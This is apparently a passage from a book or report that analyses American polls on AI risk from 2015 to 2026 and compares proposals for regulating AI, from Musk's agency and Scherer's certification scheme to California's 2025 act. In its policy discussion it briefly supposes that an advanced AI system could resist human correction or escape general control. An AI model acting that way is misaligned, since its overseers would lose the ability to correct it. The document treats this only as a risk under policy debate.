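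Education made a much bigger difference. Among people with no more than a high-school education, 54 percent were worried about AI's threat to human existence, compared with 28 percent of college graduates. Politicians, their advisers and journalists are nearly all graduates, so they would have encountered this worry less often among their colleagues than among the public.

In the same poll, more people worried about jobs and the economy than about existential risk. Seventy-two percent expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy, and 54 percent expected them to hurt people's quality of life. Some of this pessimism already existed in 1987, when 39 percent told another pollster, Cambridge Reports, that AI would do more harm than good. Monmouth got 42 percent in 2015, while the share who expected more good had fallen from 20 percent to 11 percent.

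### The Morning Consult poll of 2017

The polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans 39 questions about AI and released the results on 11 April 2017, more than three months before Musk spoke to the governors. In *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation*, Scherer (2017), who had written a paper on how the law might regulate AI, thought it was perhaps the widest-ranging public survey on AI up to then. Morning Consult ran its tracking polls online. The edition for registered voters, *National Tracking Poll #170401* (2017), covers 1,995 people interviewed between 30 March and 1 April.

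Half of respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31 percent disagreed. National regulation was more popular than international regulation, with 71 percent and 67 percent support. Republicans (74 percent) and Democrats (73 percent) supported national regulation about equally. But 48 percent of respondents had heard "not much" (27 percent) or "nothing at all" (21 percent) about AI.

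Poll respondents were evenly divided on whether the country should rely on AI more or less, at 39 percent each. When pollsters told them that machines "may become smart enough to control humans", 57 percent said they were less likely to support further research and 22 percent said they were more likely. Slightly fewer, 51 percent, said the prospect of mass unemployment made them less likely to support it.

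It is tempting to put the two best-known numbers together and say that half the country feared AI without knowing what it was. The published results don't allow this, because, as Scherer noted, they don't show how the answers to different questions overlapped. They only set limits. If A percent of a sample give one answer and B percent give another, then

max(0, A + B − 100) ≤ percentage who gave both ≤ min(A, B)

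Fifty percent of the 2,200 respondents agreed that AI was the greatest threat, and 48 percent knew little or nothing about AI. Two groups must share members only if they add up to more than 100 percent. These add up to 98, so they need not overlap at all. The overlap also can't be larger than the smaller group, so at most 1,056 respondents, or 96 percent of those who agreed, could have both agreed and known little or nothing about AI. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 24 percent of all respondents. A figure near that is plausible, because Monmouth's tables show no pattern.

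In the sample, 71 percent supported national rules for AI and 48 percent had heard little or nothing about it, so at least 19 percent, or about 420 people, were in both groups. That is at least about two in five of the people who had heard little or nothing. Scherer guessed that people who knew more about AI were less keen on regulating it, but nobody can test this with the published tables.

### The trouble with agreeing

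Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster gives them. They may want to be polite or finish quickly, or they may have no opinion and assume the statement is probably right. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. In a well-known American experiment, a majority of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and a majority of a separate group agreed with the opposite statement. The effect tends to be strongest on subjects people have not thought about, and many Americans in 2017 had not thought about AI.

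Respondents could have taken "existential threat", an unfamiliar phrase in Morning Consult's statement, to mean any very serious danger. The wording also closely resembled what Musk had said at MIT, and people who vaguely remembered his line may have agreed because it sounded familiar. A fairer question would have offered a choice, such as whether AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change was the greatest threat to human survival. The share who picked AI would almost certainly have been well below half.

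The word "greatest" could also have lowered the number. A person who thought that AI might well kill everyone, but that nuclear war was more likely to, should have disagreed. Some of the 31 percent who disagreed may have been quite worried. With errors in both directions, the 50 percent is a poor measure of how many people feared extinction, and comparing it with Monmouth's 44 percent doesn't show that fear grew by six points in two years.

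It also isn't clear what people took "AI" to mean. In 2018 researchers showed a group of Americans a list of ten products, all of which used AI, and asked which ones did, without defining the term. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 64 percent picked robots that interact with people and 63 percent picked virtual assistants. Most assumed that Google Search, Google Translate and Netflix's recommendations did not use AI. If people thought of AI as talking robots, their answers about its threat to humanity were partly based on films.

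### The other polls of 2017

The other large polls of 2017 dealt with jobs and everyday uses of AI. In May, the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 adults about automation. According to Chuan and colleagues, Pew found that Americans were more concerned than enthusiastic about machines doing many human jobs, and that 76 percent worried that robots and AI would increase inequality. These worries were much closer to what Delaney and Olson said about AI in Congress than to what Musk had told the governors.

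Northeastern University and Gallup surveyed 3,297 adults by mail. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI*, a list of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts (2022), reports that 76 percent thought AI would fundamentally change how people work and live within ten years, and that 77 percent of those people expected the change to be for the better. GovAI reports the 77 percent as a share of all Americans, but if AI Impacts is right that it covers only those who expected fundamental change, it is about 59 percent of the whole sample. The survey also found that 73 percent thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Many people must therefore have expected AI both to improve life and to cause a net loss of jobs.

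The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also commissioned a poll from Morning Consult, apparently in October 2017, and published a summary that did not give the number of people interviewed. More than half of respondents said they knew "not much" or "nothing at all" about AI, and the Chamber concluded that people needed more education about it. Majorities thought government should be at least somewhat involved in regulating AI in each of several industries, with the most support for regulation in health care. The Chamber represents businesses and was wary of regulation, so it had no reason to exaggerate this support. But the poll asked about how farms, banks and hospitals use AI, so the support for regulation doesn't show that respondents had thought about superintelligence.

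### Why support for regulation did not count for much

Although 71 percent wanted national regulation, this didn't mean voters would reward a legislator for a bill. Respondents didn't have to say what the rules should be, which taxes should pay for an agency, or what Congress should postpone to make time for the legislation. People with no strong opinion could say yes even if the issue made no difference to how they voted.

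Only 37 percent strongly supported national regulation, and strong support is a better guide than total support. Scherer considered that figure respectable but "not enough to make this a campaign issue anytime soon". He also thought opinion could change fast because so many people knew so little, and that one book, documentary or news story might be enough to change it. He expected no American regulation for at least four years, partly because of what Mnuchin had said about jobs.

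The best test of an issue's salience is whether people mention it without prompting, or how they rank it against other issues. In a Fox News poll in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, 56 percent of registered voters said they were extremely or very concerned about AI, yet it ranked only eleventh on a list of 15 concerns, level with climate change. AI is very unlikely to have ranked higher in 2016, when far fewer people had used it or heard much about it. Clinton's staff were therefore probably right to fear the subject, though none of these polls measured how much support a speech about AI would have lost her.

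### How AI ranked against other risks in 2018

The best check on the 2017 polls is Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), which reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Before any other questions about AI, each person considered five global risks from a list of 15 and estimated how likely each was to happen within ten years and how bad it would be. The survey defined a global risk as an event that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population.

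People ranked harm from AI near the bottom for both likelihood and severity, together with harm from synthetic biology. They thought natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather were the most likely, and weapons of mass destruction the most damaging. They expected harm from AI to be about as severe as a failure to deal with climate change, but less likely.

The ranking of the risks matters more than the percentages. Taken literally, the answers imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years. GovAI suggests that people were too pessimistic about the world or tended to choose the middle option, 40 to 60 percent. Either tendency would affect all 15 risks, so AI's low rank is still informative.

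Zhang and Dafoe thought this finding could mean either that the average American did not consider AI a serious global danger, or that people feared the long-run effects of advanced AI but did not expect them within ten years. Responses to a later question give the second reading some support. The question was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person does today. Twelve percent thought the result would be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction, and another 22 percent thought it would be bad on balance. Twenty-six percent expected it to be good or extremely good.

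The 12 percent figure is probably a better guide to how many people expected the worst than the 44 or 50 percent figures, because respondents had to choose a single outcome from a range that included good ones. It is still imperfect, because someone who believed there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction, which would be an enormous risk, could reasonably have chosen "on balance good".

The typical respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 54 percent. Unlike the White House council, the public expected something close to general AI within about ten years, yet it still ranked other dangers higher. Officials may have worried less because they thought general AI was far off, but that can't explain why the public gave the risk a low priority, unless people expected the harm to come long after the machines did.

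Better information might not have quickly changed public opinion. In one experiment, Zhang and Dafoe gave some people a message about AI's threat to humanity before asking whether the United States should invest more in military AI or cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The message made no detectable difference to their answers. It was only a short text in an online survey, and a film or an accident might have done more. But the experiment tested an idea Musk was relying on, that people who heard about the danger would want the government to act differently.

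In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 82 percent of people agreed that AI should be managed carefully. When asked which AI problems governments and companies should manage, they gave the highest priority to surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and data privacy. According to AI Impacts, they gave less priority to failures of critical AI systems and to making sure that an AI's goals match human values, the problem closest to the one Bostrom raised.

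### Monmouth's question in 2023

In telephone interviews with 805 adults between 26 and 30 January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) again asked how worried people were that AI could threaten human existence. Fifty-five percent were worried, up from 44 percent in the earlier poll. Most of the increase was in the share who were very worried, which rose from 16 to 25 percent.

The poll of 805 people had a margin of error of 5.7 points, and the margin on a change between two polls is larger than on either poll. Monmouth used a stricter method to calculate the error in 2023 than in 2015. Applying the stricter method to both years gives a margin of a little under eight points on the change, so the 11-point rise was probably real but could have been as small as three or four points.

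The wording was identical, but different questions came before it. In 2023, people first answered questions about ChatGPT, students cheating with it, and whether AI needed a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. The agency question came immediately before the one about human existence and may have led people to think of AI as dangerous.

Greater awareness doesn't seem to explain the rise in worry. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12 to 45 percent, the largest increase of any age group, but the share who were worried rose only from 42 to 46 percent. Worry rose more among those aged 55 and over, from 49 to 61 percent. As in its earlier poll, Monmouth found similar levels of worry among people who had heard a lot and people who had heard little. These groups are small, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

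The proposed agency had the support of 55 percent, with 41 percent against. In 2017, 71 percent had supported national regulation, but the two figures are not directly comparable because an agency with powers over a whole industry is a more specific proposal than "regulation". The agency also divided the parties, with 70 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans in favour, whereas the parties had agreed almost completely in 2017. They may have moved apart over the next six years, or they may have agreed in 2017 only because nobody had said what regulation would involve. No poll asked the same question in both years, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

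### How much the wording matters

By 2023 pollsters were asking about extinction directly, and they got very different answers. In March the polling firm Public First asked 2,052 people how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct within the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1 percent. In June the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 people for the probability that AI would lead to extinction by 2100, and the median was 15 percent. The second question covered a shorter period, so its median should, if anything, have been lower.

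Part of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, because at the end of May hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the format of the question probably mattered too. Public First offered six possible answers, and 1 percent was the third lowest, so a person who wanted to seem moderate would have chosen an answer near it. Few people have already estimated the probability of human extinction, so when a pollster asks for one, they have to make it up from whatever the question provides.

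Questions about threats in general also produce high numbers. In May 2023 The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll that again asked people to accept or reject a statement. In it, 61 percent agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future, 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent weren't sure. This question is too different from Monmouth's, which got 55 percent in January, for the two results to show a trend.

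### The polls of 2025 and 2026

Recent polls show that Americans want more regulation of AI, but their questions are mostly about daily life. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports telephone interviews with 1,562 adults between 3 and 7 April 2025. Forty-four percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Monmouth also reported 44 percent in 2015, but it had asked about the end of the human race, so the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same for a decade. Sixty-nine percent told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected.

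The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 42 percent expected a negative one. Sixty-five percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center asked again in June and July, and its tables show 68 percent, a change well within the margin of error. The figure was 80 percent among Democrats and 58 percent among Republicans.

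These results can't be compared directly with the 71 percent from 2017. Morning Consult had asked whether there should be regulation at all, while Quinnipiac and Annenberg asked whether the government had done enough, and people's answers to that depend on what they think it has already done. The public knew more about AI by 2026. That summer, only 24 percent told Annenberg they had heard little or nothing about it, half the share in the 2017 poll, although the answer options were different. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49 percent used AI chatbots, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*.

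Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, the largest change that Annenberg measured in 2026. Annenberg also asked how AI would affect 13 parts of life, from medical research to household bills, and the most negative answers were about privacy, children's safety and jobs. The list did not include extinction or loss of control, so these surveys can't show whether the worry that Monmouth measured in 2015 and 2023 has continued to grow.

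## Proposals for how government should keep pace with AI

Between 2015 and 2017, lawyers, researchers and technologists made at least six proposals for how American government should respond to AI. Most dealt with accidents and misuse, which courts and agencies can correct afterwards. Only Elon Musk's proposal would have let an official stop a company from building a system more capable than people, and he never explained how the official would decide when to do so.

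### Why the law falls behind

When a technology changes faster than the law and the agencies that govern it, lawyers call the resulting gap the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, edited a book on the subject in 2011. He blamed laws written as if technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts that were becoming slower to adjust. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gives the example of a 1986 statute on the privacy of electronic communications. Congress based it on assumptions about how such communications would work, which the internet made obsolete.

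Faster legislatures would solve only part of the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily steer a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. In 1900 a city could have restricted cars with little trouble, but hardly anyone foresaw smog or suburbs where people had to drive to buy groceries. By 1970 the harms were obvious, but millions of people had chosen their homes and jobs expecting to drive. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would help much, so he advised governments to prefer choices they could correct later.

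That advice is hard to apply to existential risk. Collingridge thought late corrections would be slow and expensive, while Bostrom feared they would be impossible because the AI system would resist them. By 2017 people had described the feared harm in advance, which is unusual for a new technology, but they couldn't show that it would happen. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017) cited the splitting of the atom as a breakthrough that had left governments in this sort of difficulty, and suggested that AI might be another.

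Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought that government lacked expertise and that the usual complaint about slow law was misguided. The Federal Trade Commission has kept up with new products because it enforces a ban on "unfair and deceptive" practices, which doesn't depend on any particular technology. But officials without their own experts have to take companies' word for things, or else they can't decide at all. If Calo is right, even a well-written law needs someone in government who can recognise when a company has broken it.

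### Musk's agency

The agency Musk described to the governors would study AI first and make rules afterwards. He called this proactive regulation because it would start work without waiting for an accident. When Governor Ducey objected that he couldn't tell what the rules would be, Musk replied, in effect, that the agency would work that out.

Musk described the agency's powers more fully on Joe Rogan's podcast. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as wanting something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He said somebody had to tell Facebook, Google or Tesla whether their work was acceptable, or at the very least inform the public about it. Approving what companies do is very different from reporting on it, and he had not clearly distinguished the two in Providence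 either.

Rogan doubted that a government agency could do the job. Musk conceded that companies sometimes capture their regulators, but thought they were more likely to capture an industry body. He compared government to a referee, who may be annoying but is better than none. He also recalled that carmakers had fought seat belts for ten to twenty years, although the data were clear and many people died in the meantime.

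The seat-belt story is a good argument for starting early, but it also shows how long his sequence could take. If companies could delay a simple rule for a decade when the evidence was clear, AI developers could surely delay one about a danger nobody had observed. If Congress had taken two years to create the agency, and the agency had taken two more to hire people and study the field and another two to issue its first rules, those rules would have arrived in 2023, after ChatGPT was released.

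Musk could reply that an agency can act quickly in an emergency once it exists. The FAA, his preferred model for a regulator, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes. By then the crashes had killed 346 people, and the FAA had earlier relied on Boeing's expertise, letting the company's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Musk therefore needed an agency for AI that could do better than the FAA.

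### Scherer's certificates

In the spring of 2016, before Musk spoke to the governors, the lawyer Matthew Scherer published a more detailed scheme in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer 2016). He began with the reasons AI would be hard to regulate. A nuclear plant or chemical factory is large and visible, and its owner is usually a big company. But anyone with a laptop can contribute to an AI project from a garage, contributors may live in different countries and never meet, and the finished system may combine parts from companies that never coordinated. Outsiders may not be able to see how it works. *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, IEET's review of the article, counts eight regulatory problems in it.

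A system that learns keeps changing after its makers sell it. Scherer worried that a court might find the harm it later caused too unforeseeable to hold the makers liable. He distinguished a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, where nobody can. Even a loss of general control might be tolerable if the system's goals matched the public's, but he thought making them match would be very hard.

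Under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a federal agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies seeking certification would submit their complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. It would assess the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals were the right ones, and whether people could keep control of it. The agency could not ban any system. Companies could sell uncertified systems but would face much greater liability if those systems hurt someone.

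Suppose a household robot injures its owner. Under Scherer's proposal, if the robot was certified, she would have to prove that somebody was negligent in designing, making or operating it. If it was uncertified, she would only have to prove that it caused the injury. She could also collect the full amount from any company in the chain, including the shop that sold it, and that company would then have to recover what it could from the others. A careful shop would therefore hesitate to stock uncertified robots. Scherer also proposed a fund to pay victims of certified systems if the companies responsible had gone bankrupt.

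Scherer proposed two ways for the agency to keep pace with AI. It would have to review its definition of AI periodically, although the legislature would have to approve any change because the definition sets the limits of the agency's power. It could also change its rules on testing immediately and hold the public consultation and the vote afterwards. Tests under these rules would be exempt from the stricter liability if they took place in a closed environment. He suggested the rules might exclude tests on networked computers, on robots, or on systems above some threshold of computing power. California's 2025 act uses a computing threshold for a related purpose.

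The weakness of the scheme is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If an accident has probability p and would cause damage D, and the company's total wealth is W, then

expected payment = p × min(D, W)

A company worth $10 billion might run a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $100 million and it has far too little reason to be careful. If the damage is human extinction, the company pays nothing because nobody is left to sue.

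Compulsory insurance, which Scherer mentioned as an alternative, would help with large accidents. Congress has required nuclear operators to carry accident insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and insurers have a financial reason to inspect reactors. But no insurer would have to pay a claim for human extinction, so premiums wouldn't reflect that risk either.

Scherer recognised that his scheme might not be enough if AI "truly poses a catastrophic risk". In that case, he wrote, something might be necessary like the FDA's approval process for drugs, which bars anyone from selling a product until the agency approves it. His certificates would still have given companies a reason to work on control and goals in less dangerous systems. Some of that work might have helped with more capable ones, for the same reason that Amodei's cleaning robot was worth studying.

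### Etzioni's three rules

Oren Etzioni, one of the researchers who had disputed Musk's warning, argued in the *New York Times* on 1 September 2017 that government should regulate "the tangible impact of A.I. systems", such as the safety of self-driving cars, rather than AI as a field, because the field was shapeless and changing fast. Legislators could then largely avoid the problem of defining AI, which Scherer had left to his proposed agency.

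Etzioni offered three rules, which Design World presented alongside Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator. It must clearly disclose that it isn't human. It may not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from the source. He also wanted the common law changed so that nobody could escape blame by saying that an AI system had done something its owner couldn't anticipate.

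The police, the courts and existing agencies would enforce most of this, acting when somebody broke a rule. The disclosure rule he had proposed was the easiest to turn into law. California passed a narrow version in 2018, making it illegal to use an undisclosed bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

Hibbard, who had criticised the White House report, thought the rule on confidential information was the most important of the three for the deeper effects of AI. But he pointed out that people would benefit from the technology only if AI systems knew all about them. If so, most people would presumably give their approval, and the rule would restrain very little.

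Rules for particular uses, such as those for cars or medical devices, can also miss a system with many uses, such as a program that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts contracts. Arbel, Tokson and Lin observed in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments had begun to consider regulating AI "not only in its particular applications, but as a technology", and that legal scholars had so far contributed little to that discussion. Etzioni's first rule partly avoids this problem because it covers anything an AI system does, but it doesn't require anyone to examine a system before its release. Killing people was already illegal, and the threat of prosecuting an operator afterwards would add no protection against extinction.

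Etzioni would not have counted this as a failure, since he didn't share Musk's fears and called his own rules "sound but far from complete". Earlier that summer, he and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni had published an article on whether government should regulate AI. A response in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI* agreed with them that fear of existential risk did not justify regulating all AI development, but said somebody still needed to monitor scientific discoveries. The three rules did not give anyone that job.

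### Permission by default

The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, published the most direct reply to people who wanted early rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) recommended "permissionless innovation", under which anyone may develop and sell a new technology unless someone makes a "compelling case" that it will seriously harm society. Government would deal with other problems if they arise. In a version of the argument published in Communications of the ACM, government should intervene only after the fact or to compensate victims.

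Their model was the commercial internet of the 1990s, which they thought had flourished because American officials mostly left it alone. They feared that developers might constantly need permission from several regulators before releasing new code. Castillo O'Sullivan later made the case for a wider audience in *Don't Let Regulators Ruin AI*, writing that AI was about to save lives in health care and transport and that forecasts of its economic benefits ran to trillions of dollars. By that argument, delay would lead to deaths, as Zuckerberg had implied in his quarrel with Musk.

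This policy of fixing problems later works well when people can repair the damage. Scherer's article discusses the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices recovered quickly, and trades can at least in theory be reversed. Regulators studied the crash and changed the rules. But the policy would not work for a disaster that left no one alive to respond.

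Supporters could reply that their exception for serious harm covers extinction. They could add that many predicted disasters never happen, and that a government which acted on every frightening story would never allow anything new. But the exception required a "compelling" case, and in 2017 nobody could make one from evidence because the systems in question didn't exist. If the evidence arrives only when such a system does, the exception may apply too late. Thierer and colleagues were willing to wait because they expected most AI to remain narrow for the next few decades, like a trading program that couldn't recommend a Chinese restaurant or a phone assistant that couldn't trade shares. General-purpose chatbots had made that forecast out of date by 2023.

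Under permission by default, a company could be free to build what it liked and still have to tell the government about it, so that someone could notice a compelling case for restricting it in time. Disclosure has drawbacks, such as paperwork and the risk that secrets leak, but it is much less burdensome than licensing.

### Calo's case for present harms

Calo wrote his primer to introduce policymakers to the whole subject. He covered fairness, the use of force, safety, privacy, and taxes and jobs. He then argued that AI did not threaten human existence, at least in anything like the foreseeable future. He objected to focusing on the threat mainly because officials who spent their time on a remote catastrophe would have less for people whom existing systems were already hurting, such as defendants whose sentences depended partly on secret risk scores.

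Calo also doubted the argument itself. He wrote that the paperclip machine has to be so primitive that it pursues one arbitrary goal, yet so advanced that it can outwit all of humanity, and he found this combination unlikely. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that skill at reaching goals doesn't bring better goals with it, is a reply to this intuition. Calo did not explain why a more capable machine would question its goal, though nobody had built a system that could show who was right.

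Calo was more worried that people might use AI to threaten society, for example by compromising nuclear security, although he thought this was unlikely to lead to extinction. He admitted that he had heard established computer scientists express some version of the doomsday fear, and wrote that if there was even a remote chance of it, "perhaps we should pay some attention to the issue".

Calo's claim about distraction depends on how officials spent their time, and the evidence from 2016 and 2017 is against it, at least in Washington. The senators at Cruz's hearing asked only a question or two about existential risk, and the FUTURE of AI Act left it out. Calo could answer that the press and wealthy donors also have limited attention, and that their choices affect which research gets done. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than one about policymakers.

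His practical advice is useful regardless of one's view of existential risk. He wanted technical staff throughout government, perhaps with a new advisory committee or a Federal Robotics Commission. He also suggested that agencies use their purchasing power to demand better products, and he reported experts' calls to remove legal barriers, such as trade secrecy, that hinder outsiders from testing AI systems. These measures would not have given officials new power to stop a dangerous system, but technical staff could have helped them judge a warning about one.

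### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, company leaders, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of them. Endorsers included Musk, Hawking, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

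Several principles dealt directly with existential risk, which was unusual among proposals of the period. Under one, people must plan for catastrophic and existential risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. Another called for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves. Under a third, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled as a race.

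The principles relied on developers to carry them out and contained no penalties. Calo wrote that companies prefer ethical standards to binding rules because nothing tangible happens to a company that changes or ignores its ethics. A laboratory that feared a careless rival could cite the principle on cooperation, but it had no way to check what the rival was doing.

The strongest argument for voluntary agreement is that it can come before law and prepare the way for it. In 2017, Scherer expected years to pass without federal rules, and he saw that time as the industry's chance to police itself. He warned that the chance could end abruptly, as it had for carmakers after Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his 1965 book about dangerous cars. Some developers made more specific promises. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that if a careful project with compatible values came close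 to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether those conditions had been met.

In August 2018, California's legislature unanimously passed a resolution endorsing the 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the state assembly, had introduced it. The resolution wasn't a law and didn't require companies to change anything, which may have made it easy for legislators to agree.

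### What would have happened in 2017

Suppose that in autumn 2017 the head of an American laboratory concludes from early results that its next system, due in six months, may exceed human ability at most mental work. The company doesn't plan to sell the system yet. The law at the time would not have required her to tell anyone in government, although the White House council had asked companies to report such milestones voluntarily. The table shows what each proposal would have changed if it had already been in force.

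| Proposal | Who would have to be told | Who could stop the work | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's agency | The agency | The agency, if its rules gave it that power | Immediately if the rules were finished, otherwise after years |
| Scherer's certificates | Nobody, unless the company applied for a certificate | Nobody, though victims could sue | After harm |
| Etzioni's rules | Nobody | A court or existing agency | Usually after a breach |
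| Thierer and colleagues' default | Nobody | Government, if someone made a compelling case | Whenever someone made it |
| Calo's expert government | Nobody, though officials might hear of it | Existing agencies, within their existing powers | Uncertain |
| Asilomar principles | Nobody by law | The developer | Immediately, if it chose to |

Most of the proposals in the table don't provide a way for officials to get the information they need. An official can't use a power, or make a compelling case, if she doesn't know that the system exists. Scherer's scheme is particularly weak in this respect because its certificates were for commercial products. A system that could outplan people might be dangerous during testing, when the company would be exempt from strict liability as long as it followed the agency's rules. His suggested limit on computing power might have removed the exemption from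 the largest experiments, but the company would still not have had to report them.

A duty to report would probably have taken little effort to administer. Calo thought that as few as seven companies, six of them American, had capabilities far beyond everyone else's, although Scherer had stressed that people could work on AI in a garage. An official could have covered most of the organizations likely to have something to report by phoning those six companies and OpenAI once a month. But unless lying carried a legal penalty, a secretive company could have misled her.

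The president also had more power than these proposals assumed. In 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report their training plans. Trump could have tried the same thing in 2017, but he would have needed a reason to require the reports and staff who could understand them, and the White House science office had lost most of its employees.

Altman's 2015 blog post would have done better in this case than most later proposals, because it called for regular disclosures to regulators and for extra precautions past a checkpoint. He went further in May 2023. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes him asking the Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. The laboratory would then have needed permission in advance, which the agency could have refused. But an agency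 without good tests might refuse safe systems or approve dangerous ones, and large companies can afford a licence more easily than their smaller competitors.

### Text that a legislature could pass

A legislator who wanted to act on existential risk in 2017 would have found very little to copy, and Musk offered no text. Scherer described the contents of a statute in detail, including a clause exempting most programs already on the market, but he meant to start a conversation rather than supply a complete draft. A committee lawyer could have turned his article into a bill in a few weeks, but it would have addressed product safety rather than existential risk. Etzioni's rules were short enough to put in a statute but included no penalties, and Calo had deliberately written an overview of the questions. The approach Thierer and colleagues recommended required no action from Congress.

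The Asilomar principles were the only one of the six texts that a legislature adopted, and the adoption had no legal force. The advisory committee bill in Congress contained a definition of AI that later drafters could reuse. *America's First AI Legislation* called that definition very broad. It covered any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve its performance, which would include an ordinary spam filter. That breadth is harmless in a bill that creates a committee, but a safety rule with the same definition would have applied to much of the software industry.

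### The pacing problem in 2025 and 2026

Later proposals also tried to combine the expertise of companies with the authority of government. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. They proposed that government require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Private regulators could hire faster than a government agency, but companies might choose the most lenient one, so government would have to watch the regulators closely. In 2025 a California bill, which didn't become law that year, combined this idea with one much like Scherer's. Private bodies would certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return.

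The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, restated Collingridge's problem in January 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when a danger appears. The 2026 edition repeated the point and added that capabilities were improving quickly while evidence about risks was still slow to arrive. In June 2025, experts advising Governor Newsom took a similar view and recommended that California require more disclosure, protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, so that it would have better evidence before considering stronger rules. This resembles Musk's proposal that government gain insight first and make rules later.

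California's 2025 act also requires a state department to review the act's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Changes may be needed because a threshold measured in computing operations can go out of date quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones on many tests, although outside estimates put its training far below the 10^26 operations that California later chose as its threshold. Scherer had anticipated this problem when he proposed periodic review of definitions, but California's legislature still has to vote on any change the department recommends.

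The head of an AI laboratory would face different obligations in California today than in 2017. If her company were large enough for the full requirements of a state act, it would have to send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. If a safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, she would have to tell the authorities within 24 hours. The state could fine the company up to $1 million for each violation, but it could not use the act to order her to stop.
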